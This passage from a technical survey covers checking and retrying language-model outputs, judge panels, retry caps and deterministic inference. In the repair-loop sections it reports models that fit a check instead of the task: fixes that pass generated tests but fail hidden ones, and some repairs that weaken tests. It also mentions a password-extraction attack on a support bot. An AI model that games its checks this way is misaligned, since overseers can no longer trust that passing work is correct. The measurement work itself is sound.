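When f = 0, the argument for a low cap no longer applies. Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers as the main example. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, so it does not accept an invalid one, however many attempts the model makes. If the invoice check had f = 0 and s = 0.95, coverage would be 69% with one attempt, 82% with a cap of three and 100% with no cap, and every accepted invoice would be correct. A hard invoice would need 21 draws on average, which would take more computing time but would not reduce accuracy. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, because the checker verifies only that the proof proves the formal statement.

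Resampling can also help when the check is imperfect. For a single case, accepting the first output that passes changes the chance of a correct result from p to ps/a. This is a gain of p(1 − p)(s − f)/a, which is positive whenever s is greater than f. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) reaches an equivalent result, in which the benefit is proportional to s − f, known as Youden's index. The expected number of draws is 1/a. For the invoices, the gain is 9 percentage points on easy pages, with an average of 1.2 draws, and 28 points on hard pages, with an average of 7 draws.

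These gains are consistent with the rising wrong share. An unlimited loop gets 33% of the hard invoices right, up from 5% when the first draw is used unchecked. But it does harm compared with a loop that stops early, because it gives most hard invoices a wrong answer instead of leaving them unanswered.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, consider a company with many cases and a limited number of attempts. Their method gives every case one attempt, removes the cases whose outputs pass, and then starts a second round with the rest. They prove that this yields at least as many correct accepted answers as any other way of distributing independent attempts, as long as s is greater than f, because each rejection makes it more likely that the case is hard. For the invoices, the chance that an attempt ends in a correct acceptance falls from 69% in the first round to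 36% in the second and 12% in the third.

They also simulated checks that make errors on two sets of questions. One check accepted 25% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small Llama model got a correct answer accepted for 77% of the problems with one attempt each, and for 90% with double the budget. On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder set, the share rose from 44% to 63% with three times the budget, then stopped rising. With a perfect check, it reached 76% with three times the budget and 87% with five times. Resampling helped even with the poor check, but the plateau at 63% suggests that the check had already accepted wrong answers to nearly all the remaining questions, so they were no longer being resampled.

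If the check is too weak, it may be better to raise p, the chance that a sample is correct. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model writes practice problems related to the task, and a copy of the model trains on them before attempting the original problem. The paper compares this with ordinary resampling and other methods on difficult programming problems, using real test cases and artificial checks that rejected 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. The new method did best at every strength, and its lead grew as the check got weaker. With no check, the average share of correct programs rose by 35 percentage points. The exception was problems that the original model almost never solved. The method needs a training run for each problem and changes the model's weights, so recomputing an output later would require the adapted weights.

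### Several votes on each output

Another way to lower f is to collect more than one verdict on each output. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) describes a system in which n copies of a model judge each output independently. The system accepts the output if at least k copies approve it. Otherwise, it draws a new output and holds a new vote. The copies can disagree because each one samples its reasoning at a temperature above 0.

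The panel accepts an output when at least k of its n copies approve it. If each copy approves a wrong output with probability q, the panel accepts that output with probability equal to the sum of C(n, i) q^i (1 − q)^(n − i) for i from k to n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n votes. Replacing q with each copy's approval rate for correct outputs gives the new s. Both results then go into the wrong-share formula as before.

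Watts and Sokol tried this on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved an algebra problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. Without a panel of judges, the model ended with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 runs. Single judges approved 20.6% of the wrong answers and 72.9% of the correct ones. With six judges, 15.6% of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong. In the second task, an attacker tried to get a password out of a customer service bot, and the panel reduced the leak rate from 22% to 3.2%.

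The paper gives the rule as four approvals out of six, but the predictions it reports for both tasks match its formula for three out of six. On the algebra task, it reports a prediction of 15.5% wrong answers, while the formula gives less than 4% for four approvals. The threshold was therefore probably three, and anyone reusing these numbers should check this first.

The calculation assumes that every wrong output has the same chance of approval, but some errors are more convincing than others, and those survive a vote. Watts and Sokol therefore made a second estimate that gives each sampled output its own approval rate, measured with 50 judgments. On the algebra task, a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 50 times as much as a single unchecked answer under equal rates and 109 times as much under separate rates. On the password task, the cost rises from 41 to 160 times. For the actual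 password test, the equal-rate estimate was 2.2%, just below the 95% interval of 2.3% to 4.5% around the observed rate. The separate-rate estimate of 4.2% was within that interval.

Even the second estimate cannot support a figure like one in a trillion, because it comes from only 62 wrong answers on one task and 11 leaks on the other. By the exact formula for zero events, a type of leak that accounts for up to 24% of all leaks could be missing from a sample of 11. If the judges usually approved that type, it would dominate the outputs that pass. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate falls exponentially with cost, provided that the output with the highest approval rate is a good one. They acknowledge that no one can entirely guarantee this when the number of possible outputs is huge. If the condition fails, a larger panel with a high threshold raises the failure rate, because it filters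 out the good outputs and keeps the convincing bad one.

Using different models as judges solves only part of the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. By a standard formula, that makes them equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. A panel is still better than one judge, but multiplying individual error rates together greatly overestimates the improvement.

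### Rerunning a judge until it approves

A judge that samples its verdict can reject an output on one call and approve it on the next. If the system calls the judge again after each rejection and stops at the first approval, a wrong output with approval rate q passes within m calls with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. The formula for the retry loop has the same form, but the effect here is much worse because each new call can change only the verdict, leaving the output wrong.

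The approval rates from the algebra task show the size of the effect. The table assumes that all wrong answers have the same approval rate, that judge calls are independent, and that the system draws a new answer whenever the rule rejects one.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Wrong answers that pass | Correct answers that pass | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 21% | 73% | 32% |
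| Up to three calls, stopping at the first approval | 50% | 98% | 45% |
| At least two approvals in three calls | 11% | 82% | 18% |
| Three approvals in three calls | 0.9% | 39% | 3.6% |

Calling the judge three times on the same answer can make the check better or worse, depending on how the system combines the verdicts. If the system calls the judge up to ten times and accepts the answer at the first approval, 90% of wrong answers pass, and 60% of accepted answers are wrong. With no limit on calls, every answer eventually passes, and 62% of accepted answers are wrong, the same as with no judge.

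If the judge approves some wrong answers more often than others, repeated calls change the pass rate of wrong answers less in both directions. Fewer than 50% would pass within three calls, because an answer that the judge almost never approves gains little from extra chances. More than 0.9% would get three approvals in a row. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* includes the correlation between repeated calls in its model for this reason. At the extreme, a judge with a fixed seed and a repeatable computation returns the same verdict every time, so asking again can neither get a rejected answer approved nor correct a wrong approval.

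Few developers would deliberately choose to stop at the first approval, but a program can do this by accident if it treats a rejection like a timeout and calls the judge again. It can also happen when someone reruns the check on a stored output as a diagnostic test, then accepts the output because it passed. If a rejected output passes on the rerun, the evidence is one approval in two calls. To use that output, the team needs a rule that counts both verdicts and was set before the team saw either one.

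A related problem arises when the model that writes the output receives the judge's objections. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that revises its own prompts this way, with up to three attempts after each type of rejection, and warns that such a loop can converge on what satisfies the judge instead of what the task requires. Because the model retains every earlier objection, f may rise from one attempt to the next, in which case the formulas for independent draws would understate the share of wrong outputs. The system reruns its mechanical checks on every revision before it reaches the judge, which at least prevents a revision from gaining approval by breaking something those checks can detect.

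## Choosing between a new sample, a repair, a fixed computation and a person

After a failed check, a system can draw a new sample or attempt a repair, which means showing the model the rejected output and why it was rejected. It can also restrict what the model can write, calculate the value with ordinary code, try another model, or hand the case to a person. The best choice depends mainly on what caused the failure and how much the check reveals about the error.

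### A new sample or a repair

*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) compared drawing a new sample with repairing the failed one on 72 tasks: 40 Python problems from HumanEval+, 16 database queries and 16 shell commands. Two small models running on a local machine, Ornith 1.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, each wrote a first program for every task. The system kept any program that passed a simple public check. If a program failed, the model made two separate second attempts, a new sample from the original prompt alone and a repair after seeing its program and the check's diagnostic. Rykhtik later graded the results with fuller, hidden tests.

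| | First program only | With one new sample | With one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornith | 51.4% (37 of 72) | 59.7% (43) | 52.8% (38) |
| Gemma | 55.6% (40 of 72) | 62.5% (45) | 63.9% (46) |

These differences come from very few tasks. The check rejected 18 of Ornith's first programs, and a new sample fixed 6 of them while a repair fixed 1. It rejected 23 of Gemma's, and a new sample fixed 5 while a repair fixed 6.

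None of the four planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. The smallest adjusted p-value, 0.125, was for Ornith's gain from new samples, where six tasks changed from fail to pass and none from pass to fail. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of all six changes going the same way would be 2 × 0.5^6, or 0.031, and the correction multiplies this by four. At least eight tasks would have had to change, all in the same direction, for the adjusted p-value to fall below 0.05. The study is too small to show which response is better, or that they are equally good.

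The check limited what either response could fix. It accepted 17 wrong first programs from Ornith and 9 from Gemma, and the system never retried an accepted program. Even if every retry had succeeded, the success rates would have been only 76.4% and 87.5%. For 16 of the 40 Python problems, the check had no examples to run and tested little more than whether the program loaded. Ornith's 17 false acceptances outnumber the 12 rejected tasks that a new sample failed to fix, so a better check might have helped this model more than a better retry.

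*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for repair. Twelve models, most of them much stronger than Rykhtik's, wrote programs for 81 optimization problems, using a prescribed method for each. A judge model read each program to check whether it followed the method. Of 972 first attempts, 119 failed. One new sample fixed 67 of these (56%), and one repair fixed 94 (79%). With up to ten attempts, new samples fixed 110 and repairs fixed 117. The paper's headline success rates, 66% for repairs and 39% for new samples, count every retry. This exaggerates the difference, because new samples left more cases unsolved after the first retry, and these difficult cases then failed repeatedly.

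Repair worked best when the feedback identified the defect. After the judge rejected a program's method and gave a written reason, the next repair succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the program's answer was valid but not good enough, the feedback indicated only that the answer had to improve, and the next repair succeeded in 25 of 64 cases.

Many of the rejected programs labeled an answer optimal without proving it. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 92 of the 96 programs with this defect. On one problem, it made the mistake in all ten independent attempts, while a single repair produced the same answer with the missing proof step. If the graders had not required a proof, repair's lead over new samples after one retry would have been 8 cases instead of 27. Much of repair's advantage therefore came from one model's systematic error, a kind that new samples rarely fix.

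A successful repair doesn't prove that the model used the error message. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) gave small code models four attempts at each of 40 tasks that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Prompts with real error information led to a passing program on 10 tasks, and placebo prompts with the same form but no useful information about the error did so on 12. İşcan set the rules of the comparison in advance and warns that the result does not show that the two kinds of prompt are equivalent. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the study used only public tests, so its result need not conflict with *DecompGym*, where much stronger models were given specific reasons for the failure.

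A retry can also spoil a correct output that the check rejected by mistake. According to *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), replacing every rejected output increases the number of correct outputs only if πR > (1 − π)D, where π is the share of rejected outputs that are wrong, R is the share of those that the retry corrects, and D is the share of correct but rejected outputs that the retry spoils. In the paper's test on 1,319 questions, replacing every rejected answer increased the number of correct answers by only 8.

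For independent new samples, this is the earlier condition that the check must pass correct outputs more often than wrong ones. A repair may have a higher D, because the prompt tells the model that its correct output is wrong. For example, if a supplier has added up an invoice wrongly, a model that read every figure correctly can satisfy the sum check only by changing one of them.

### Fitting the check instead of the task

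For the smudged invoice, a repair prompt might include the mismatch between the sum of the items (473.00) and the total (500.00). The model can satisfy the check by rereading the second item and correcting it, or by wrongly changing the total to 473.00.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem on 449 bug reports from real software projects. For each report, one system wrote a fix and another wrote a test, and the researchers then checked the fix against hidden tests from the project's developers. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 fixes passed the generated test on the first attempt, and 50 of these (22%) failed the hidden tests. The other 220 went through a repair loop of up to 15 rounds, in which the model could change the fix or the test. This produced 22 more passes, of which 14 (64%) failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, the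 rates were 33% and 59%.

The repair loop received only the cases that had already failed, which were probably harder, so the increase from 22% to 64% overstates the effect of repair. Of Claude's 8 apparent successes, one had been correct from the start, and the loop broke two other correct fixes, leaving a net gain of 5.

Hiding the test from Claude did not solve the problem. When Claude was told only whether the fix had passed and given some diagnostic information, 13 of 18 passing fixes failed the hidden tests. Without the diagnostic information, 8 of 14 did. These samples are too small to show which version of the prompt is safest.

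Models seem to tamper with a check less often than they write a fix that is too narrow. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026) studied models that update old tests to match new code, and found that only 7 of 375 sampled repairs weakened the test. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), 16% of the repair errors were fixes that passed the available tests but missed the intended behavior. One such fix stopped a particular function call from causing a failure but did not make the function copy data as the developers intended.

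A team that uses repair should therefore keep a second check that never appears in the repair prompt and run it on the final output. If the output fails this check, the case should go to a person, because sending the reason for the failure back to the model would turn the second check into another target.

### Preventing invalid outputs

A system can prevent some failures while the model is writing by using masking. At each step, a program works out which tokens can still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Every output completed this way has the required form, so an invoice reply cannot lack a total or have a letter in an amount.

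However, masking changes how often the model produces each valid output. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, give the example of a model that writes eight sentences with equal probability, half of them starting with "Adam". A rule allows only one of the "Adam" sentences and all four of the others, so each valid sentence should appear a fifth of the time. With masking, the model still starts with "Adam" half the time, so the one valid "Adam" sentence makes up half of all outputs.

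The invoice shows why this matters, even with only two tokens. The example treats each amount as one token and assumes the other items are right. The model writes 185.50 for the second item with probability 0.7 and 158.50 with probability 0.3. In either case, it then writes a total of 500.00 with probability 0.99 and 473.00 with probability 0.01. The table compares a mask that enforces the sum check with rejection sampling, which draws complete outputs and discards the ones that fail.

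| Second item and total | Model's probability | Sum check | Share after rejection sampling | Share after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185.50, 500.00 (correct) | 0.693 | Passes | 99.6% | 70% |
| 185.50, 473.00 | 0.007 | Fails | 0% | 0% |
| 158.50, 500.00 | 0.297 | Fails | 0% | 0% |
| 158.50, 473.00 | 0.003 | Passes | 0.4% | 30% |

The mask allows both values for the second item, because each has a total that fits. Once the model has written 158.50, the mask allows only 473.00 as the total. Every invoice then passes the sum check, but 30% are wrong, so the check no longer detects this misreading.

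Rejection sampling keeps the valid outputs in their original proportions (the conditional distribution). It needs 1/Z draws on average, where Z is the probability that a complete output is valid. For this invoice, Z is 0.696, so the average is 1.4 draws. If one output in a thousand were valid, it would take 1,000 draws on average, while masking would still need one.

This only works if the system discards whole outputs. Discarding and redrawing single tokens gives the same distribution as masking, as Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. Their method corrects the distortion: it generates several outputs in parallel and weights each one by the probability that the allowed tokens had before the restriction. On the invoice, the weight is 0.99 after 185.50 and 0.01 after 158.50. Multiplying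 these by 0.7 and 0.3 restores the proportions of 0.693 to 0.003.

Engineers can also use this weight as a warning. A value of 0.01 means the model assigned the allowed tokens only a 1% probability, so without the mask it would almost certainly have written something else.

Masking is therefore best for rules about form, such as field names and number formats. Rules that compare one part of the content with another, like the sum check, are more useful when applied after the model has finished.

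### Calculating the value with ordinary code

If a fixed rule determines a value from trusted data, the model doesn't need to produce it. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on investment orders. The broker charged $2.50 for each $1,000 or part of $1,000 in an order, so splitting a $900 order into two $450 orders raised the fee from $2.50 to $5.00. A program rejected any recommendation that incurred an avoidable fee, included an order below $250 or broke another fixed rule. Each model attempted 24 difficult scenarios three times with each of three prompts.

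| Prompt | Valid runs, GPT-5.5 | Valid runs, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 60% | 53% |
| Task and written rules | 58% | 57% |
| Task and arithmetic already done by code | 100% | 99% |

The written rules made almost no difference, so a repair message that only repeated them would probably have achieved little. Barbieri and colleagues conclude that most failures came from computation rather than judgment. This is clear for GPT-5.5, whose invalid runs all contained arithmetic errors. Opus 4.8 usually failed by returning no amounts at all, as it did in 30 of its 72 runs with the shortest prompt. These count as computational failures only if the model omitted the amounts because it could not calculate them. Supplying the arithmetic eliminated these failures, which supports that interpretation but does not prove it.

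The researchers also found that their early limit of 500 tokens had cut off some replies, which then looked like abstentions, so they raised the limit to 4,000 before the reported runs.

Ordinary code can be wrong too. An earlier version of the researchers' planning program split orders of $625 to $1,000 unnecessarily, which added a fee, the same mistake that GPT-5.5 made. The researchers found the bug by running the program with different amounts of cash, then fixed it and added a test to keep it from returning. It is much harder to do this for a model's arithmetic.

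The scenarios concentrated on fees and order sizes, so they don't show how often computation causes failures in other work. They suggest that the model should choose what to buy and code should calculate the size of each order.

### Trying another model

A second model is most useful if it gets right the cases that the first gets wrong. Software engineers once hoped for the same from independent teams of programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and the system takes a majority vote of the results. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the method's main assumption, that the versions fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a missile-defense program from the same specification without communicating, then ran all the versions on a million random inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have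 if their errors had been independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed 200 entry tests. On 429 of the million inputs, at least two of these programs failed, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The shared failures came from a few kinds of bug, many of which the researchers traced to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

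Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average for three would have been below one, because the chance of at least two failing on the same input would have been about three times the square of a single program's failure rate.

Different models also give the same wrong answers to ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When both were wrong, two closely related Llama models chose the same answer 97% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models, so replacing one strong model with another may help less than their scores suggest.

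Models from different vendors can make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But some pairs of models share far fewer mistakes than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer, out of the cases in which at least one was wrong. Across four example pairs, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%.

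Shared errors harm a majority vote more than they harm switching to another model after a failed check. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A system that switches models could use some of those correct answers if its check can recognize them. A second model repeating the first one's answer is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

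The best way to choose a second model is to test it on the first model's failures. A team can collect cases the first model got wrong in nearly every draw, run each candidate on them, and have a person count the correct answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* likewise uses a pilot to estimate the correlation for each pair of models. A candidate's average accuracy can be misleading, because most of its correct answers may be on cases the first model already handles.

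### Matching the response to the failure

The table gives a first choice for each situation. More than one row can apply to a case, such as a reply that has the wrong form and also contains a misread amount.

| Situation | First response | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The check rejects an answer known to be right | Correct the check and run it again on the stored output | The corrected check may be too lenient |
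| The connection or hardware failed temporarily | Send the same request again | The fault may be permanent |
| Few new samples fail | Draw a new sample, up to the retry cap | A wrong output may pass |
| Most new samples fail, and the check can name the defect | Repair the output, then run a check that the model has not seen | The model may fit the check instead of the task |
| The output has the wrong form | Mask invalid tokens, then check the content | Masking may favor a wrong output |
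| A fixed rule gives the value from trusted data | Calculate it with ordinary code | A bug will affect every similar case |
| Most new samples fail, and the check gives no useful reason | Try a model that did well on such failures in a pilot | Both models may make the same error |
| The input is unreadable or contradictory, or the system has reached the retry cap | Hand the case to a person | People cost more and also make mistakes |

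### Setting the retry cap

A team can set the retry cap by comparing the cost of another attempt with the cost of handing the case over. Let h be the cost of giving a case to a person, w the cost of accepting a wrong output, and c the cost of one more attempt, including the check. The next attempt has probability g of producing a correct accepted output and probability b of producing a wrong one. Handing over now costs h. Trying once more and handing over only if the check rejects the output costs, on average,

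c + bw + (1 − g − b)h.

The next attempt is therefore worthwhile if

(g + b)h > c + bw.

If the attempt itself costs very little, this becomes b/(g + b) < h/w. The left side is the fraction of outputs accepted at that attempt that are wrong, so the system should continue only while this fraction is below h/w.

In the earlier mixture of easy and hard invoices, 3.7% of the outputs accepted on the first attempt were wrong, followed by 14.7% on the second and 42% on the third. By the same formulas, the figure for the fourth is 61%. If a person costs $3 per invoice, the best caps are:

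| Cost of accepting a wrong invoice | h/w | Retry cap |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 3% | 0 (a person handles every invoice) |
| $40 | 7.5% | 1 |
| $15 | 20% | 2 |
| $6 | 50% | 3 |

People make mistakes too. If they get a share e of these cases wrong, the cost of those errors, ew, should be added to h.

The cost of an attempt matters more as the acceptance rate falls. At 2 cents per attempt, each accepted invoice costs about 3 cents on the first attempt, when 72% pass, and about 10 cents on the third, when 21% pass. *The Retry Tax* (2026) calls the resulting rise in the average cost per completed task the "retry tax". That average includes the money spent on tasks that never pass.

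The rule caps attempts at two or three for the invoices only because the wrong share rises with each attempt. If all cases were equally difficult and attempts cost nothing, the rule would allow either no attempts or as many as it takes to get an acceptance. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) analyzes this simpler case and notes that more attempts can reduce the expected benefit even when computation is free.

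To apply the rule, a team needs to measure the share of accepted outputs that are wrong at each attempt number. If 11 of 300 randomly sampled outputs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, the share is 3.7%, with an upper 95% limit of about 6.5%. A first attempt would then be justified at a threshold (h/w) of 7.5%. New samples, repairs and outputs from another model need separate measurements because their error rates can differ. Later attempts produce fewer accepted outputs to examine, and if the upper limit is still above h/w, the cautious choice is a lower cap on attempts.

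Some systems use the last output when every attempt has failed the check. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyzes such a policy and notes that it affects correctness but not the cost of the attempts. With a cap of three attempts, fewer than 1% of the invoices kept this way would be correct, so those cases should go to a person.

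## Making a single model call exactly repeatable

Recomputation works as a diagnostic test only if an intact system returns the same output from the same boundary condition. A model server with ordinary settings often returns different outputs, even at temperature 0, because other people's requests affect how it rounds its sums. Engineers can remove that effect, but this slows the server, and the methods work better for some models than others.

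### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Computers store a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three decimal digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, each addition gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, so the total is 100. If two processor cores take two numbers each, the first core gets 100 and the second gets 0.8, and their sum of 100.8 rounds to 101. The exact answer is 101.2. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

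A language model computes its logits from a very large number of such sums. Kernels, the routines that do this on a graphics processor (GPU), divide the work in whatever way is fastest for the current batch of requests. A large batch has enough work for each core to compute whole sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so a kernel may split each sum between several cores, as in the example. The batch size depends on how many other requests the server is handling, which the user cannot see or control.

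The resulting differences are tiny and usually leave the most probable token unchanged, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A slight change in rounding can reverse the order, so that greedy decoding picks "butter". That token becomes part of the input to every later step, so the rest of the text may differ too.

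This is how Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different texts from 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt. All 1,000 texts shared their first 102 tokens and split at the 103rd, where 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *LLM-42* when they ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under load. The two versions of a text often matched for hundreds of tokens, but a second difference usually followed almost immediately after the first.

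Thinking Machines Lab and Gond and colleagues both say that a language model normally generates text without atomic adds, which some kernels use to add numbers in the order that parallel cores finish. That varying order is a popular explanation for why repeated calls give different results. Joshi and colleagues list it among the causes, and so does *From Accuracy to Auditability* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of repeatability in financial AI. In a demonstration that supports the first view, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results, but multiplying one row alone gave a different result from multiplying it along with 2,047 others. If Thinking Machines Lab and Gond and colleagues are right, the hardware is already repeatable for a given batch, and engineers only have to stop the batch from affecting the order of addition.

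### Fixing the order of addition

Normalization, matrix multiplication and attention are the three operations in a language model that add up long lists of numbers. A batch-invariant kernel has to add the numbers for a given request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab describes how to do this for each operation.

Normalization rescales the numbers that represent a token. The usual version, RMSNorm, divides each number by the root mean square of all the numbers, so it needs the sum of their squares. The batch-invariant kernel computes each token's entire sum on one core at every batch size. When there are few tokens, other cores are idle, but the step is short anyway.

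In matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a sum of products. Fast kernels calculate the result in rectangular tiles. For a small batch, they may use smaller tiles, switch to different processor instructions, or split each sum between cores, and any of these can change the order of addition. The batch-invariant kernel uses one tile size and one type of instruction for every batch, and never splits a sum. Thinking Machines Lab's version was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues found a much larger slowdown for one matrix shape in a Llama model, where the lab's kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for cuBLAS. The slowdown evidently depends a lot on the matrix and the GPU.

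Attention combines information from all the earlier tokens, whose numbers the server keeps in a cache. If a kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, how it groups them depends on how many are already in the cache. For example, with blocks of 32, a kernel needs three blocks for 80 cached tokens and two for 48 new ones, five in total, but only four if it handles all 128 together. Writing the new tokens' numbers into the cache before the calculation keeps the layout the same every time.

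Attention over a long text is slow unless several cores share each sum. The usual method splits the sum into enough parts to keep the GPU busy, such as four parts of 250 tokens for a 1,000-token text, and the number of parts changes with the batch. The batch-invariant method fixes the size of the parts instead. With a size of 256 tokens, a 1,000-token text is always split into three full parts and one of 232.

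LMSYS also had to change how SGLang splits long prompts, which it processes in chunks. Suppose a chunk holds 8,192 tokens, two prompts of 6,000 tokens are waiting, and the fixed part size is 2,048. SGLang would normally fill the chunk with the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, cutting the second prompt 144 tokens into its second part. The cut would move if the first prompt were longer or shorter. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts only at multiples of the part size, so it takes 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next chunk.

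Even with batch-invariant kernels, the output can depend on the batch if the server chooses kernels by batch size, because two such kernels can round the same sum differently (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Detent*). The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang avoid this by using one conservative kernel for each operation. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps the faster kernels and fixes only the values that let the batch affect the choice of kernel, such as the number of parts attention is split into. An automatic analysis found six such values for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and nine for a Qwen model. Detent then tunes them to the expected traffic and holds them constant while the server runs.

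### Verifying, padding and higher precision

LLM-42 (Gond et al.) lets rounding vary while the server generates tokens, then corrects any tokens that changed as a result. The server first generates a few tokens at full speed in ordinary batches. It then runs the same model over those positions in a pass of fixed size, which always adds numbers in the same order. Suppose the server has generated three tokens. If the second pass produces the same three, the server keeps them, along with a fourth token from that pass. If the first mismatch is at the second token, the server keeps the first token, replaces the second with the one from the pass, and discards the third.

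The server also overwrites the cached numbers with those from the fixed pass, because the numbers can differ slightly even when the tokens match. The user receives only tokens that have been through this process. The process corrects only rounding, so it normally won't fix an invoice the model misread.

In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the server recomputed 6.8% of tokens when each pass covered 32 tokens and 46.4% when each covered 256. Longer passes are more efficient per token, however, so LLM-42 combines short stretches from several requests into one pass. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

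LLM-42 can restrict this work to the requests that need it. In one test, SGLang's ordinary mode produced 931 tokens per second across 11 requests. When one of the 11 had to be repeatable, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all of them down and the total fell to 415, while LLM-42 reached 911. This suits a system in which only some outputs are important enough to investigate. However, the system has to decide which calls must be repeatable before making them, because an ordinary run that fails its check may be impossible to repeat.

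*CoRun* (2026) instead gives every batch the same shape. It processes each prompt separately and, while generating, pads the batch with dummy rows to a fixed size, so ordinary kernels add in the same order every time. According to the paper, throughput is 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels, and the method works best when there are many simultaneous requests that all have to be repeatable.

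Higher precision makes rounding differences smaller. In the example with four numbers, a machine that kept four digits would get 101.2 in either order. Most servers use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three decimal digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory but does all calculations in FP32.

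Yuan and colleagues describe the determinism of FP32 as "near-perfect". According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), LayerCast reduced the share of problems with differing outputs to below 3.4%, while using 34% less memory than running in FP32 throughout. Higher precision makes near-ties rarer, but the order of addition still varies, so a mismatch after recomputation could mean either a hardware fault or an unusually close tie. However, higher precision also reduces differences between types of GPU, which batch-invariant kernels do not remove.

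### How well the current modes work

Both vLLM and SGLang have a deterministic mode that an operator can turn on with a single setting. vLLM's mode is still labeled beta and now supports NVIDIA GPUs with compute capability 8.0 or higher and some AMD and Intel processors. An earlier version of vLLM's page listed 9.0 as the minimum capability for NVIDIA GPUs. SGLang supports three attention kernels in this mode, but one, FlashInfer, cannot reuse the cached start of an earlier prompt.

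Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether these modes return exactly the same logits when the server handles the same request in different ways. They varied the batch, the size of the chunks in which the server read the prompt, whether the server generated a text token by token or read the same text in, and whether it took the start of the prompt from the cache. The table shows how many pairs of results matched in every bit.

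| Deterministic mode and attention kernel | Model | Batch | Prompt chunks | Generated or read in | Cached start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with either kernel; SGLang with FlashAttention 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| SGLang with Triton | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
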